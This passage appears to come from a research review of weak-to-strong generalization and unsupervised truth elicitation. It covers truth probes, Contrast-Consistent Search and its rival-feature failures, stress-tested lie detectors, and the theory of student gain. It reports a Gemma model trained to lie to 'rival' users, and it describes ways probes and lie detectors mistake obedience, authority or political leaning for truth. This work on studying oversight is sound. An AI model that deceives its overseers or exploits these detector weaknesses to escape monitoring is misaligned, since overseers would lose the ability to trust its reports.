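The task mattered too. On the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap for sentiment but only 49% for subtraction. (For a few datasets, including the one based on SciQ, the models' answers as Alice and as Bob differed too little for a reliable figure.)

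Quirky models may make this look easier than it would be after ordinary training on weak labels. Each model was trained to answer truthfully for Alice, which put pressure on it to keep computing the truth. Some of Bob's errors also require the true answer, since a model has to find a sum before it can add one to the sum's first digit. Neither pressure exists when a student is trained only on weak labels.

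### One truth direction or many?

Recent results suggest that a single direction in a model's activations may separate true from false on every task, but that training on one task usually won't find it. If developers could find this direction using easy questions, they could then use it on questions nobody can check.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets. Probes trained on any of three question-answering datasets that mostly test factual recall also worked on the other two, but probes trained on biology or mathematics mostly did not work on other datasets. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found even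 less overlap between science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions, with no pair scoring above 0.31 in any of five models.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that these low similarities are partly misleading. Activations have thousands of dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than a hundred, so ordinary cosine similarity mostly compares dimensions that don't affect the probe's answers. When they weighted each dimension by how much the activations varied along it, similarity predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine).

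Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes failed almost completely (AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all these kinds of data together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and task-specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one task finds a mixture of the two.

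This can be reconciled with Azizian and colleagues' results. They also found that a single probe trained on all seven datasets nearly matched separate probes for each, but performance dropped substantially when they left out the dataset used for testing. So one direction can serve many tasks if the developer has labels for all of them, but it may not work on a new task, as it would need to for overseeing work that can't be checked.

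The amount of calculation a task requires may explain some of the differences between tasks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated statements, but only from the middle layers onwards. In earlier layers it got nearly all the negated statements backwards, presumably because it had learned the wording instead of the truth. The probe did much worse when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country, even though the facts were the same kind. Probes trained on single sums also did much worse on calculations with two or three operations.

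If weak labels worked best where the truth is easiest to read with a linear probe, they should bring out factual recall more easily than multi-step reasoning. The contrast between SciQ and BoolQ loosely fits this prediction, since BoolQ requires a model to work out an answer from a passage. But ICM's labels worked almost as well as ground truth on maths problems that take several steps. This may be because the solutions to those problems spell out each step, while Poulis and colleagues' equations leave the model to find the intermediate results.

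### Is the explanation circular?

If "salient" means that a model can learn a concept from poor evidence, weak labels work for salient concepts by definition. The hypothesis explains something only if researchers measure salience separately, before they see how well the student does, and few have done so.

| Study | How it decides what is salient | Separate from the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Lovering and colleagues | Measures the MDL of each feature | Yes |
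| Burns and colleagues, reward modelling | Assumes that training on relevant text raises salience | No separate measurement |
| Wen and colleagues, poems | Designs a preference the model could not guess | Predicted in advance, but not measured |
| Canavan and colleagues | Looks at which feature the elicitation methods find | No |

The clearest example of this problem is Canavan and colleagues' study, where most methods sorted political comments by political leaning even when prompted about factual accuracy. The researchers attribute this to political leaning being more salient. They may well be right, but their evidence that it was more salient is the same sorting result.

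Lovering and colleagues provide the best evidence that the hypothesis has predictive content, because they measured extractability separately and found that it predicted what the models learned. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't establish causation. Their labels were also always correct, so the study doesn't show whether the result holds when a rival feature fits the labels better than the truth does.

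A proper test would measure how easily the truth can be extracted from the student on a few dozen tasks before it sees any weak labels. It would then use the same rate and pattern of label errors on every task and check whether the measurements predicted PGR. None of these studies did this. Burns and colleagues had prompting results for seven tasks, but they report averages, so we can't tell whether the tasks with better prompting accuracy also had higher PGR.

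Even if salience passed that test, it would be hard to use for work that nobody can check, which is where it matters most. A developer could measure how easy the supervisor's answers are to predict using only weak labels, but measuring how easy the truth is to extract takes true labels, which don't exist for such work. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by using the two models' internal representations to predict which mistakes the student will inherit from the supervisor.

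## What happens when another feature is more salient than the truth?

When two concepts fit a training signal equally well, a model tends to learn the more salient one, which may not be the truth. The signal can be labels or a consistency condition used in their place. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) points out that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so something other than the examples must determine which one a model learns.

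Si, Friedman and colleagues (*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, 2023) tested which feature GPT-3 uses when two fit the labels equally well. Their prompt contained 16 labelled reviews, with positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or for subject. In the test reviews, the two features implied different labels, as in a positive review of a restaurant. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment, which is probably what most users would want.

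On BoolQ, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow features, such as whether every word of the question also appeared in the passage, while a version trained to follow instructions relied on the answer to the question. A similar reliance on shallow features might help explain why weak labels recovered so little on BoolQ in Lang and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment used different models and a different training method.

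A strong preference can be hard to override. On average, the instruction-following version used the alternative feature on 30.5% of the test examples. That figure rose to only 54.7% when Si and colleagues added an instruction naming the feature, and to only 51.6% when they instead included examples in the prompt that fitted no other feature.

### Correct labels can fit the wrong concept

A probe can learn the wrong concept even if every label is right. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to show this. The prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1), and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The true bit and the rewarded answer are therefore always the same on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials, so a probe trained only on ally trials may have learned either.

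Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival in the test. A truth probe fitted on the ally trials then had an average AUC of 0.006 on the rival trials, ranking them almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, which indicates that the model still represented the truth. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969. In every case, the labels on the ally trials matched both the truth and the model's answer, and which of the two the probe tracked depended on the model.

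The game is a very easy case because the prompt contains the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples.

Published lie detectors show the same weakness on more varied data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such probes detect falsehood or something that usually goes with it, such as disobeying an instruction. One question asked for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The right answer, 13, came in round brackets and so broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, 11, followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUC below 0.4, so they usually rated the obedient wrong answer as the more truthful. (The exception scored 0.956 here but ranked answers backwards in some of the other tests.)

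Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions with an instruction to answer falsely, so that the obedient answer was the false one. The probe scored 1.000 on this test and on two others aimed at features known to compete with truth. They had designed the training data to separate those features from truth, so the perfect scores are unsurprising. The probe's score of 0.976 on answers given in the role of characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, is a better sign.

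### Using consistency in place of labels

Without labels, a method needs some other way to pick out the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using logic. (Burns is also the first author of the 2023 weak-to-strong experiment.) If the answer to a question is yes, it can't also be no, and they argued that few other features in a language model obey such a rule. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), works as follows:

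1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations on both texts.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two texts would be the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Write p(yes) and p(no) for the two probabilities. The probe minimises this loss, averaged over all questions:

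loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for outputting 0.5 for everything, which would satisfy the first. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Swapping true and false in the probe's output would not change the loss. In their evaluation, Burns, Ye and colleagues chose whichever of the two assignments was more accurate on the test set, which uses a little information about the labels.

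CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. In the model that these examples misled most, direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

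Burns, Ye and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations on the paired texts differ most and ignores logical consistency. It reached 70.1% accuracy, which suggests that consistency might contribute little to their own method's accuracy. They took the result as evidence that truth is a salient feature. It also means that a method could succeed by finding the most salient feature, as long as that feature happens to be the truth.

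### Any feature can pass the consistency test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe gives the "Yes" text the value h and the "No" text the value 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two values is always 0. The probe gets the lowest possible loss by detecting only whether the question mentions an animal.

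The animal appears in both texts, so the property itself doesn't change between them. The combination of the property and the answer does flip, and the loss requires only that flip.

The proof shows only that such a probe exists. It may not be linear, or training may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the first, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. CCS, PCA and a clustering method had all judged the reviews' sentiment well without the added words, but with them, their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. PCA and clustering now sorted the reviews by the added word. CCS did so perfectly in many runs but not in others, depending only on the probe's random starting values.

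In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The prompt encouraged this by describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result. They also point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice, rather than anything about Alice's beliefs.

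The effect was weaker when the opinion was only implied. In a topic classification task, example answers showed Alice deliberately misclassifying companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers about companies, but PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate.

Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still encoded the truth. The labels helped because the competing feature was random. About half the reviews that Alice called positive were actually negative, and the correct label on each of those trained the probe to ignore her opinion.

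In a post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues gave a probability of over 95% that CCS would not be directly useful for aligning AI, and 70% that consistency-based methods in general would not be. They doubted the wider class mainly because a capable model can represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth.

### Rivals that occur in real data

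Nobody's data contains random bananas. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried rivals that a developer might plausibly meet, and a wider range of methods. All the methods started from a base Llama 3.1 model and used no correct labels for the task itself:

- Prompting methods asked the model directly, or repeatedly with its own earlier answers as examples (bootstrapped prompting).
- Unsupervised probes used CCS or PCA.
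- Easy-to-hard probes learned from correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the same direction would separate true from false elsewhere.

The researchers also combined CCS with the easy labels, and built ensembles that pooled 128 or 256 probes.

For the first test, they gave the 8-billion-parameter model school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which solution was better. They then added a rival feature to one of the two solutions at random. In one version, the prompt included "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by one of the answers. In others, one solution had odd punctuation or was in the past or future tense. Two further datasets already contained a rival feature.

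| Question in the prompt | Rival feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which maths solution is more correct? | A professor's agreement | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| The same | Extra punctuation | Most methods changed by less than 5 points |
| The same | Changed tense | Most methods changed by less than 2 points |
| Is this political statement factually correct? | Political leaning | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes matched leaning better than correctness |
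| Is this news comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better |

The maths result is the easiest to interpret, because the problems and solutions were the same with and without the professor's opinion. It is less clear that the model was wrong to be influenced by that opinion, since a professor's view is usually good evidence and nothing in the prompt suggested that this one was guessing. In real use, though, the opinion might come from a mistaken user, and a method meant to find what the model knows would then return the user's error.

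The political statements came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and their political leaning had no correlation with their accuracy. When the prompt was about leaning instead, every method correctly tracked it. Missing knowledge may explain some of the failure on accuracy, since a small model can't contain the facts needed to check every politician's claim, but that alone would lead to guesses rather than consistent sorting by party.

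The easy-to-hard probe also failed on these statements, although all its labels were correct. A statement about two numbers has no political leaning, so the probe probably couldn't learn from those labels to ignore political leaning.

### One-sided data and unanswerable questions

Canavan and colleagues' second test used training sets in which nearly every example has the same answer. A developer looking for malicious code, for instance, will mostly have harmless examples. When all the maths solutions were incorrect, CCS and PCA did as well as on balanced data, or better. They did much worse when all the solutions were correct, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The good result is surprising for CCS. If every claim in the set is false, then every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false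 along with the difference in the last word.

Results were poorer on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in their post *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* that unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, and they attribute this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so a method that sorted them by length would barely have separated the two.

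The third test used the 70-billion-parameter model and mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. The measure was the share of the spread in scores that came from the maths solutions. This share would be 50% if a method treated both kinds alike, and close to 100% if it gave all the political statements a middling score. None of the methods reached 60%. Some had learned to tell maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting marked every liberal answer correct.

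Canavan and colleagues' results show which feature a method finds when it has no labels for the task. They did not test fine-tuning or training on weak labels, and weak labels could be enough to rule out a competing feature unrelated to the truth.

### When weak labels carry a spurious correlation

Weak labels help less when the rival feature usually agrees with the truth. In photographs, cows tend to stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well by using the background. The link between animal and background is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in most of the data but isn't part of the concept. Cows in deserts and camels in pastures form the minority group.

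*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses what happens when a student learns from a supervisor in this situation. In the paper's mathematical model, both the supervisor and the student can represent the animal well enough to label every picture correctly. The supervisor makes mistakes because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels, and its representation mixes up the animal and the background more than the student's does.

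Their formulas are simplest when the student has plenty of weak labels and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. Let s be the share of minority examples in the supervisor's training data, u the share in the student's, and t the share in the test. Then, up to a common factor,

supervisor error = k + D(t − s)²

student error = 1 + D(u − s)²

Here k (at least 2) measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of the background is, and D measures how different the two groups are in the supervisor's representation. If the student's data has the same mix as the supervisor's (u = s), the second term of the student's error disappears and the student always has a lower error than the supervisor. A different mix can reverse the result. For example, when k = 3, D = 50, and the supervisor is trained with 40% minority examples but tested with 50%, the supervisor's error is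 3.5, and the student's depends on its own data as follows.

| Minority share in the student's data | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 5.5 |

With a 10% share, the student is worse than its supervisor, and more weak labels would not change that. The supervisor is most reliable on the mix of backgrounds it learned from, just as a line fitted to data predicts most reliably near the average of the points used to fit it. If the student's pictures have a different mix, the supervisor's errors about backgrounds no longer average out, and the student learns them as if they were facts about the animals.

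The formulas also imply that balancing the student's data can backfire. If the supervisor learned from 5% minority examples, the student gains most from data with about the same imbalance. (The best share moves away from the supervisor's when the two models represent backgrounds in similar ways.)

Liu and colleagues checked these predictions on four image datasets, including birds against land or water and cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. They used pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models and trained only the final layer of each. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When it was trained on the original data, with at most 5% minority examples, students gained on average if their own data was equally imbalanced, and gained less as it became more balanced. This is consistent with the ImageNet-C result in *Weak-to-Strong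 Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, where the supervisor labelled unfamiliar images.

The theory explains the harm from mismatched data better than it explains salience. Neither model in the theory has a built-in preference for the background, so the supervisor would become perfect with enough labels. A language model in which political leaning is more salient than accuracy does have a built-in preference, and the formulas don't include it.

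The proposed repair adds a second round of training. After the student learns from the weak labels, the developer keeps only the examples on which the student is most confident and trains it on them again, with a loss that penalizes disagreement with the weak label less than cross-entropy does. If the student gives the weak label probability v, the new loss is (1 − v^q)/q, where q lies between 0 and 1. This loss is close to cross-entropy when q is near 0 and proportional to the mean absolute error when q = 1.

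The second round raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with a mean relative gain of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. On the bird dataset, accuracy on the worst-off group rose by 21%. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data and the student's data was balanced, selecting confident examples mattered more than the new loss. The selection tended to drop minority examples, which moved the student's data back towards the supervisor's mix. It is surprising that this would help a minority group, and nobody has shown that it works on language tasks or when the whole network is fine-tuned.

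### Which datasets are most at risk?

Labels can favor the truth over the rival feature only on examples where the two disagree, because a correct label on any other example fits both. Suppose they disagree on 10% of the examples, and the supervisor sides with the rival on 60% of those and makes no other mistakes. The labels are then 94% accurate, but the rival matches 96% of them, so a student that fits them as closely as possible will learn the rival. A supervisor that made random errors on 30% of all examples would be much less accurate but also much less likely to teach the student the rival, because it would side with the truth on 70% of the disagreements.

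A dataset in which the truth and a more salient rival feature rarely disagree is risky even if its labels are good. If the two never disagree, as in Jayabahu's ally trials, even perfect labels don't help. Easy examples carry a similar risk if the rival feature never varies in them. A rival feature unrelated to the truth is mainly a problem for methods that use no labels, because it disagrees with the truth often enough for labels to distinguish the two.

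The competing features that did the most damage in realistic data were an authority's opinion, political leaning and toxicity. Representing these features helps a language model predict what people will write next. Changing the tense of a solution had almost no effect. The results with "Banana" and "Shed" show that a meaningless feature can also override the truth if it is prominent enough, so a developer can't rule out a feature just because it seems irrelevant.

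Developers can test for a rival feature by collecting examples on which it disagrees with the truth, but they have to think of it first. On Gemma 4, one of the older lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested was nearly perfect on all three tests for known rivals. But when the model played a character with false beliefs, the detector's AUC for telling true answers from false ones was 0.171. The researchers have not yet identified what it was tracking.

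## What do mathematical models say the student can gain?

Under certain assumptions, theorists can prove that a student will outperform its supervisor and calculate by how much. The classical theory of noisy labels is poorly suited to this because it assumes that wrong labels are random, which a weak model's are not. Since 2024, theorists have instead analysed the student and supervisor directly, starting from what each can represent and what the student learned in pretraining.

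### Gain equal to disagreement

The simplest result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The student has to predict a number, such as a quality score, and every error is an average squared difference. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The student keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only a final function of them. The functions available to it form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also available. All linear functions of the features form such a set.
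- The student finds the available function that comes closest to the supervisor's answers.
- The truth is one of the available functions.

Then

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The proof is short. Write T for the true answer, W for the supervisor's and S for the student's. Expanding the square gives

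supervisor error = student error + misfit + 2 × average of (T − S)(S − W)

so it is enough to show that the last average isn't negative. Imagine moving the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth. The new function is still available, because the set is convex, and its squared distance from the supervisor is

misfit + 2t × average of (T − S)(S − W) + t² × student error

This can't be smaller than the misfit, because the student was already as close to the supervisor as it could get. When t is tiny, the t² term is negligible, so the average must be zero or positive. Geometrically, the student is the projection of the supervisor onto the set of functions the student can express.

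Suppose four essays all deserve a 6, and a supervisor gives them 4, 6, 7 and 9. The student's features don't distinguish the essays, so it has to give all four the same score, and the best fit is 6.5. The supervisor's error is 3.5, the misfit is 3.25 and the student's error is 0.25, which is exactly the difference. (With linear functions it always is, because the student can also move away from the truth, and that forces the average to be zero.)

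This student does better because it can't copy the supervisor's scores. If its features had captured whatever swayed the supervisor, it would have reproduced the scores 4, 6, 7 and 9 without any misfit or gain, much like Burns and colleagues' SciQ probes.

The guarantee weakens when the set doesn't contain the true function. If the best available function has error ε, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to √ε. This amount can be large, because even an ε of 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1, more than the whole misfit in the first example. Training on n weak labels adds another term that shrinks as 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels.

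Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly on synthetic data, and closely when small transformers supervised a larger one in predicting properties of molecules. They also tried picking the supervisor, out of eight, with the smallest supervisor error minus misfit. For one molecular property, this selected the best student, but its error was 1.07 where the simple formula predicts 0.90. All eight students had higher errors than the formula predicts, so the extra terms matter in practice.

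Disagreement between the student and its supervisor doesn't show which model is right. When the researchers swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, instead of how much better. The swap can also happen by accident. With little pretraining data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one, and the larger network, as the student, did worse than its supervisor.

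*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, a measure of error suited to classification. For classification, the paper also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student average k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. The gain is still measured in loss, not accuracy. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 8 of 100 two-way questions could be 8 points more accurate than the supervisor or 8 points less.

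### Mislabelled examples with correctly labelled neighbours

Misfit measures how much a student gains, but not which errors it corrects. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) link the correction of errors to similarity between examples. (They are not the group that compared SciQ with BoolQ.) Each example has neighbours, such as paraphrases of a film review. A student is robust on an example if it gives the same answer to all the example's neighbours.

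Among the examples that share one true answer, the supervisor mislabels a share α, which must be below one half. The main assumption, called expansion, is that correctly labelled examples have plenty of mislabelled neighbours. If the student is right and robust on a share g of the correctly labelled examples, the neighbours of those examples must include at least a share c × g of the mislabelled ones. Because the student is robust there, it gives those neighbours the same true answer and so corrects their labels.

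With α = 0.2, c = 0.8 and g = 0.9, the student corrects at least 72% of the wrong labels. Its error is at most 0.2 × 28% + 0.8 × 10% = 13.6%, compared with the supervisor's 20%. With c = 0.2, the upper bound on its error is 24.4%, so improvement is not guaranteed.

Nobody can observe g without true labels, so the theorem uses the student's rate of disagreement with the weak labels, D:

student error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × (share of examples where the student isn't robust)

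The bound applies as long as the student fits the labels reasonably well and g isn't too small. If c were 0 and the student were robust everywhere, the bound would be D + α, the worst case, in which every disagreement between the student and the labels is a new mistake.

More disagreement between the student and the labels raises Lang and colleagues' bound on the student's error but lowers Charikar and colleagues' bound. The results are compatible because Charikar and colleagues assume that the student fits the labels as closely as its features allow, whereas Lang and colleagues also cover students that fit the labels badly. For those students, disagreement may just mean more mistakes.

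One test of the theory used film reviews and a very crude supervisor. The supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier trained on a pretrained model's sentence representations. A language model generated the paraphrases that served as neighbours.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
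|---|---|---|
| Labels the rule gets wrong | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Upper bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error (worst of five runs) | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. On reviews the rule had not labeled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing. A student that only counted words could have matched the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", but it would have learned nothing else.

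This is one dataset with two labels, but it is a rare case where a theory distinguishes a success from a failure using a quantity measured on real data. The measurement is approximate. Checking expansion exactly for every group of examples is intractable, so the researchers retrained the student on different samples and took the lowest value they found. They also needed true labels to identify the examples the rule got wrong.

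The theory's implications for other tasks depend on what counts as a neighbour. A paraphrase of a positive review is still positive. In chess, moving one pawn can change the best move, so a position may have few neighbours with the same answer. When the task is to predict preferences, a paraphrase of a long response is usually also long, so a supervisor that favours length will mislabel the neighbours too, and c will be low. These are guesses, because the experiments did not measure expansion for chess or preferences.

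### Errors that the student's features can express

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) brings in the supervisor's features as well. Both models learn linear functions of fixed features with squared error. The analysis splits each model's features into a main part, which a sample estimates well, and a remainder that has little effect on new examples. Let y be the list of true labels for n examples. Then, for large samples,

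gap ≈ (1/n) × ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²

where the gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the strong ceiling's.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. P_w keeps the part of the labels that the supervisor can express through its main features, so (I − P_w)y is the supervisor's error. P_s then keeps the part of that error that the student can express. The student inherits this part and filters out the rest. Li and Cai use the same division to choose between supervisors.

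The paper gives a small example. The true label y is a random number with variance 1. The supervisor sees only a blend of y and an unrelated random number z, in which y has weight √η and z has weight √(1 − η). Its best prediction is ηy + √(η(1 − η))z. The student's main feature is y itself. It can't express z, so it learns ηy. With η = 0.6:

- The supervisor's error is 1 − η = 0.40.
- The student filters out the z part, which accounts for 0.24.
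- It inherits the other part, the supervisor's habit of predicting values that are too small, which leaves an error of (1 − η)² = 0.16.

The misfit on new examples is also 0.24, so Charikar and colleagues' formula gives the same answer. On the training examples, however, the student can match every weak label by using its remaining, noise-like features to memorise z. Those features contribute almost nothing on new examples, so the memorising does no harm, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Because misfit may be zero on the training set, a developer has to measure it on new examples.

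*Discrepancies are Virtue* studies a related linear problem in terms of variance and intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of feature directions that fine-tuning uses. A supervisor trained on few labels makes partly random errors in the directions it uses. The student inherits these errors if it uses the same directions, but if it shares few of them, most of the errors act as noise and average out.

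### Predicting the student's error without labels

The formula for the gap contains the true labels, but an upper limit on the gap doesn't need them. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces the labels with the worst case, the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list of labels:

predictor = ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖

A developer runs both models on the same unlabelled inputs, keeps the feature directions that vary most, and computes this number. A low value means the supervisor can express nearly everything the student can, so the student has little error to inherit.

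The language experiments used 52 models. In one set, 22 small embedding models (which turn a text into a list of numbers) supervised a larger one on two datasets of everyday moral judgements. In the other, 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B on SciQ, Amazon product reviews and CosmosQA, with full fine-tuning. On all five tasks, the predictor correlated strongly with the student's error. It also predicted the error well among the smaller supervisors, where model size predicted it poorly.

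The method has four settings. For the Qwen experiments, the researchers tuned these settings on each dataset and reported the best result. Even the worst settings gave a rank correlation of about 0.6. For the moral judgements, they chose the settings using half of the supervisors and tested on the other half. The correlation averaged 0.89 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. Tuning requires some true labels, though the researchers expect a small number to be enough.

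The more serious limitation is that the experiments only compared supervisors on the same task, with the same student. The predictor can help a developer choose a supervisor for SciQ, but the experiments don't show that it can be used to compare the student's likely gains on SciQ and CosmosQA. It also has the same value for two different concepts on the same inputs, such as the sentiment and the subject of a set of reviews, even though one may be much easier to elicit. Since supervisors with better features are usually also more accurate, some of the correlation may only reflect that more accurate supervisors produce better students.

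### Too few weak labels, or too many

Whether the student succeeds at all can depend on the number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, consider linear classifiers with far more features than examples. The supervisor learns from n correct labels, which are too few for it to do noticeably better than guessing. The student fits every weak label, and it has all of the supervisor's features, so it could imitate the supervisor perfectly.

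One theorem shows that the student's accuracy jumps from guessing to nearly perfect when the number of weak labels passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly each model's features emphasise the direction that determines the correct label. With one choice of values, it is n^1.3, where n is the number of correct labels the supervisor learned from. If n is 1,000, the student needs around 8,000 weak labels, ignoring constants. If the student's features emphasise the true direction too little, the student fails throughout the range the theorem covers.

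The jump is sharp only in the limit of very large n and when the truth lines up exactly with one of the student's most prominent feature directions. Simulations with n = 50 showed a gradual rise. Wu and Sahai also expect, but haven't proved, a third outcome in which the student learns to imitate the supervisor. They expect this when the weak labels far outnumber the features, or when the supervisor's errors are moderately prominent in the student's features.

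Oh and colleagues prove a similar split for neural networks that learn their own features. When data are scarce, the student fits all the weak labels, including the wrong ones, and either generalises almost perfectly or overfits harmfully, depending on how much data it has. The proof again relies on many images having both easy and hard features. For a real task, this would mean a student can learn a difficult cue only if that cue often appears alongside one the supervisor has learned.

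### A head start from pretraining

Yao and colleagues model what pretraining contributes before the student sees any weak labels. In their model, the right answer depends on a single direction in a space of d dimensions, which the student has to find. The student starts from the direction in which the pretraining data vary most. The relation between direction and answer is complicated enough that the gradient is almost zero near a random starting point. A student that starts at random makes no progress with a number of examples proportional to d, even if every label is correct.

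A student that starts close enough to the truth can make progress. For large d, the bound on its average squared distance from the true direction is

distance² ≤ λ × (starting value) + (1 − λ) × (floor)

floor = (term for the step size) + 2(φ/μ)²

Here λ falls from 1 as training goes on, φ is how far the weak labels can pull the student's updates off course, and μ is how strongly the true signal pulls them back. A better starting point gets the student into the region where the bound applies, but only better labels or a stronger signal can lower the part of the floor that depends on φ.

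The proof guarantees progress only if the student starts in a tiny region, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from the truth for the three functions the researchers worked out. In simulations, students that started up to about 50 degrees away succeeded. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student ends up better than its supervisor, because the supervisor may be closer to the truth than the floor. It predicts that the student levels off, but in the simulations too much training moved the student back towards the supervisor.

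In experiments with saved pretraining snapshots, the accuracy of a linear probe predicted how well the student would do. For Pythia on a harmlessness dataset, R² was about 0.90, meaning that probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance between snapshots. Probe accuracy was a better predictor than the model's pretraining loss. This is partly unsurprising, because the students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations. The experiments also compared stages of one model, so they don't show that probes can predict which tasks will go well.

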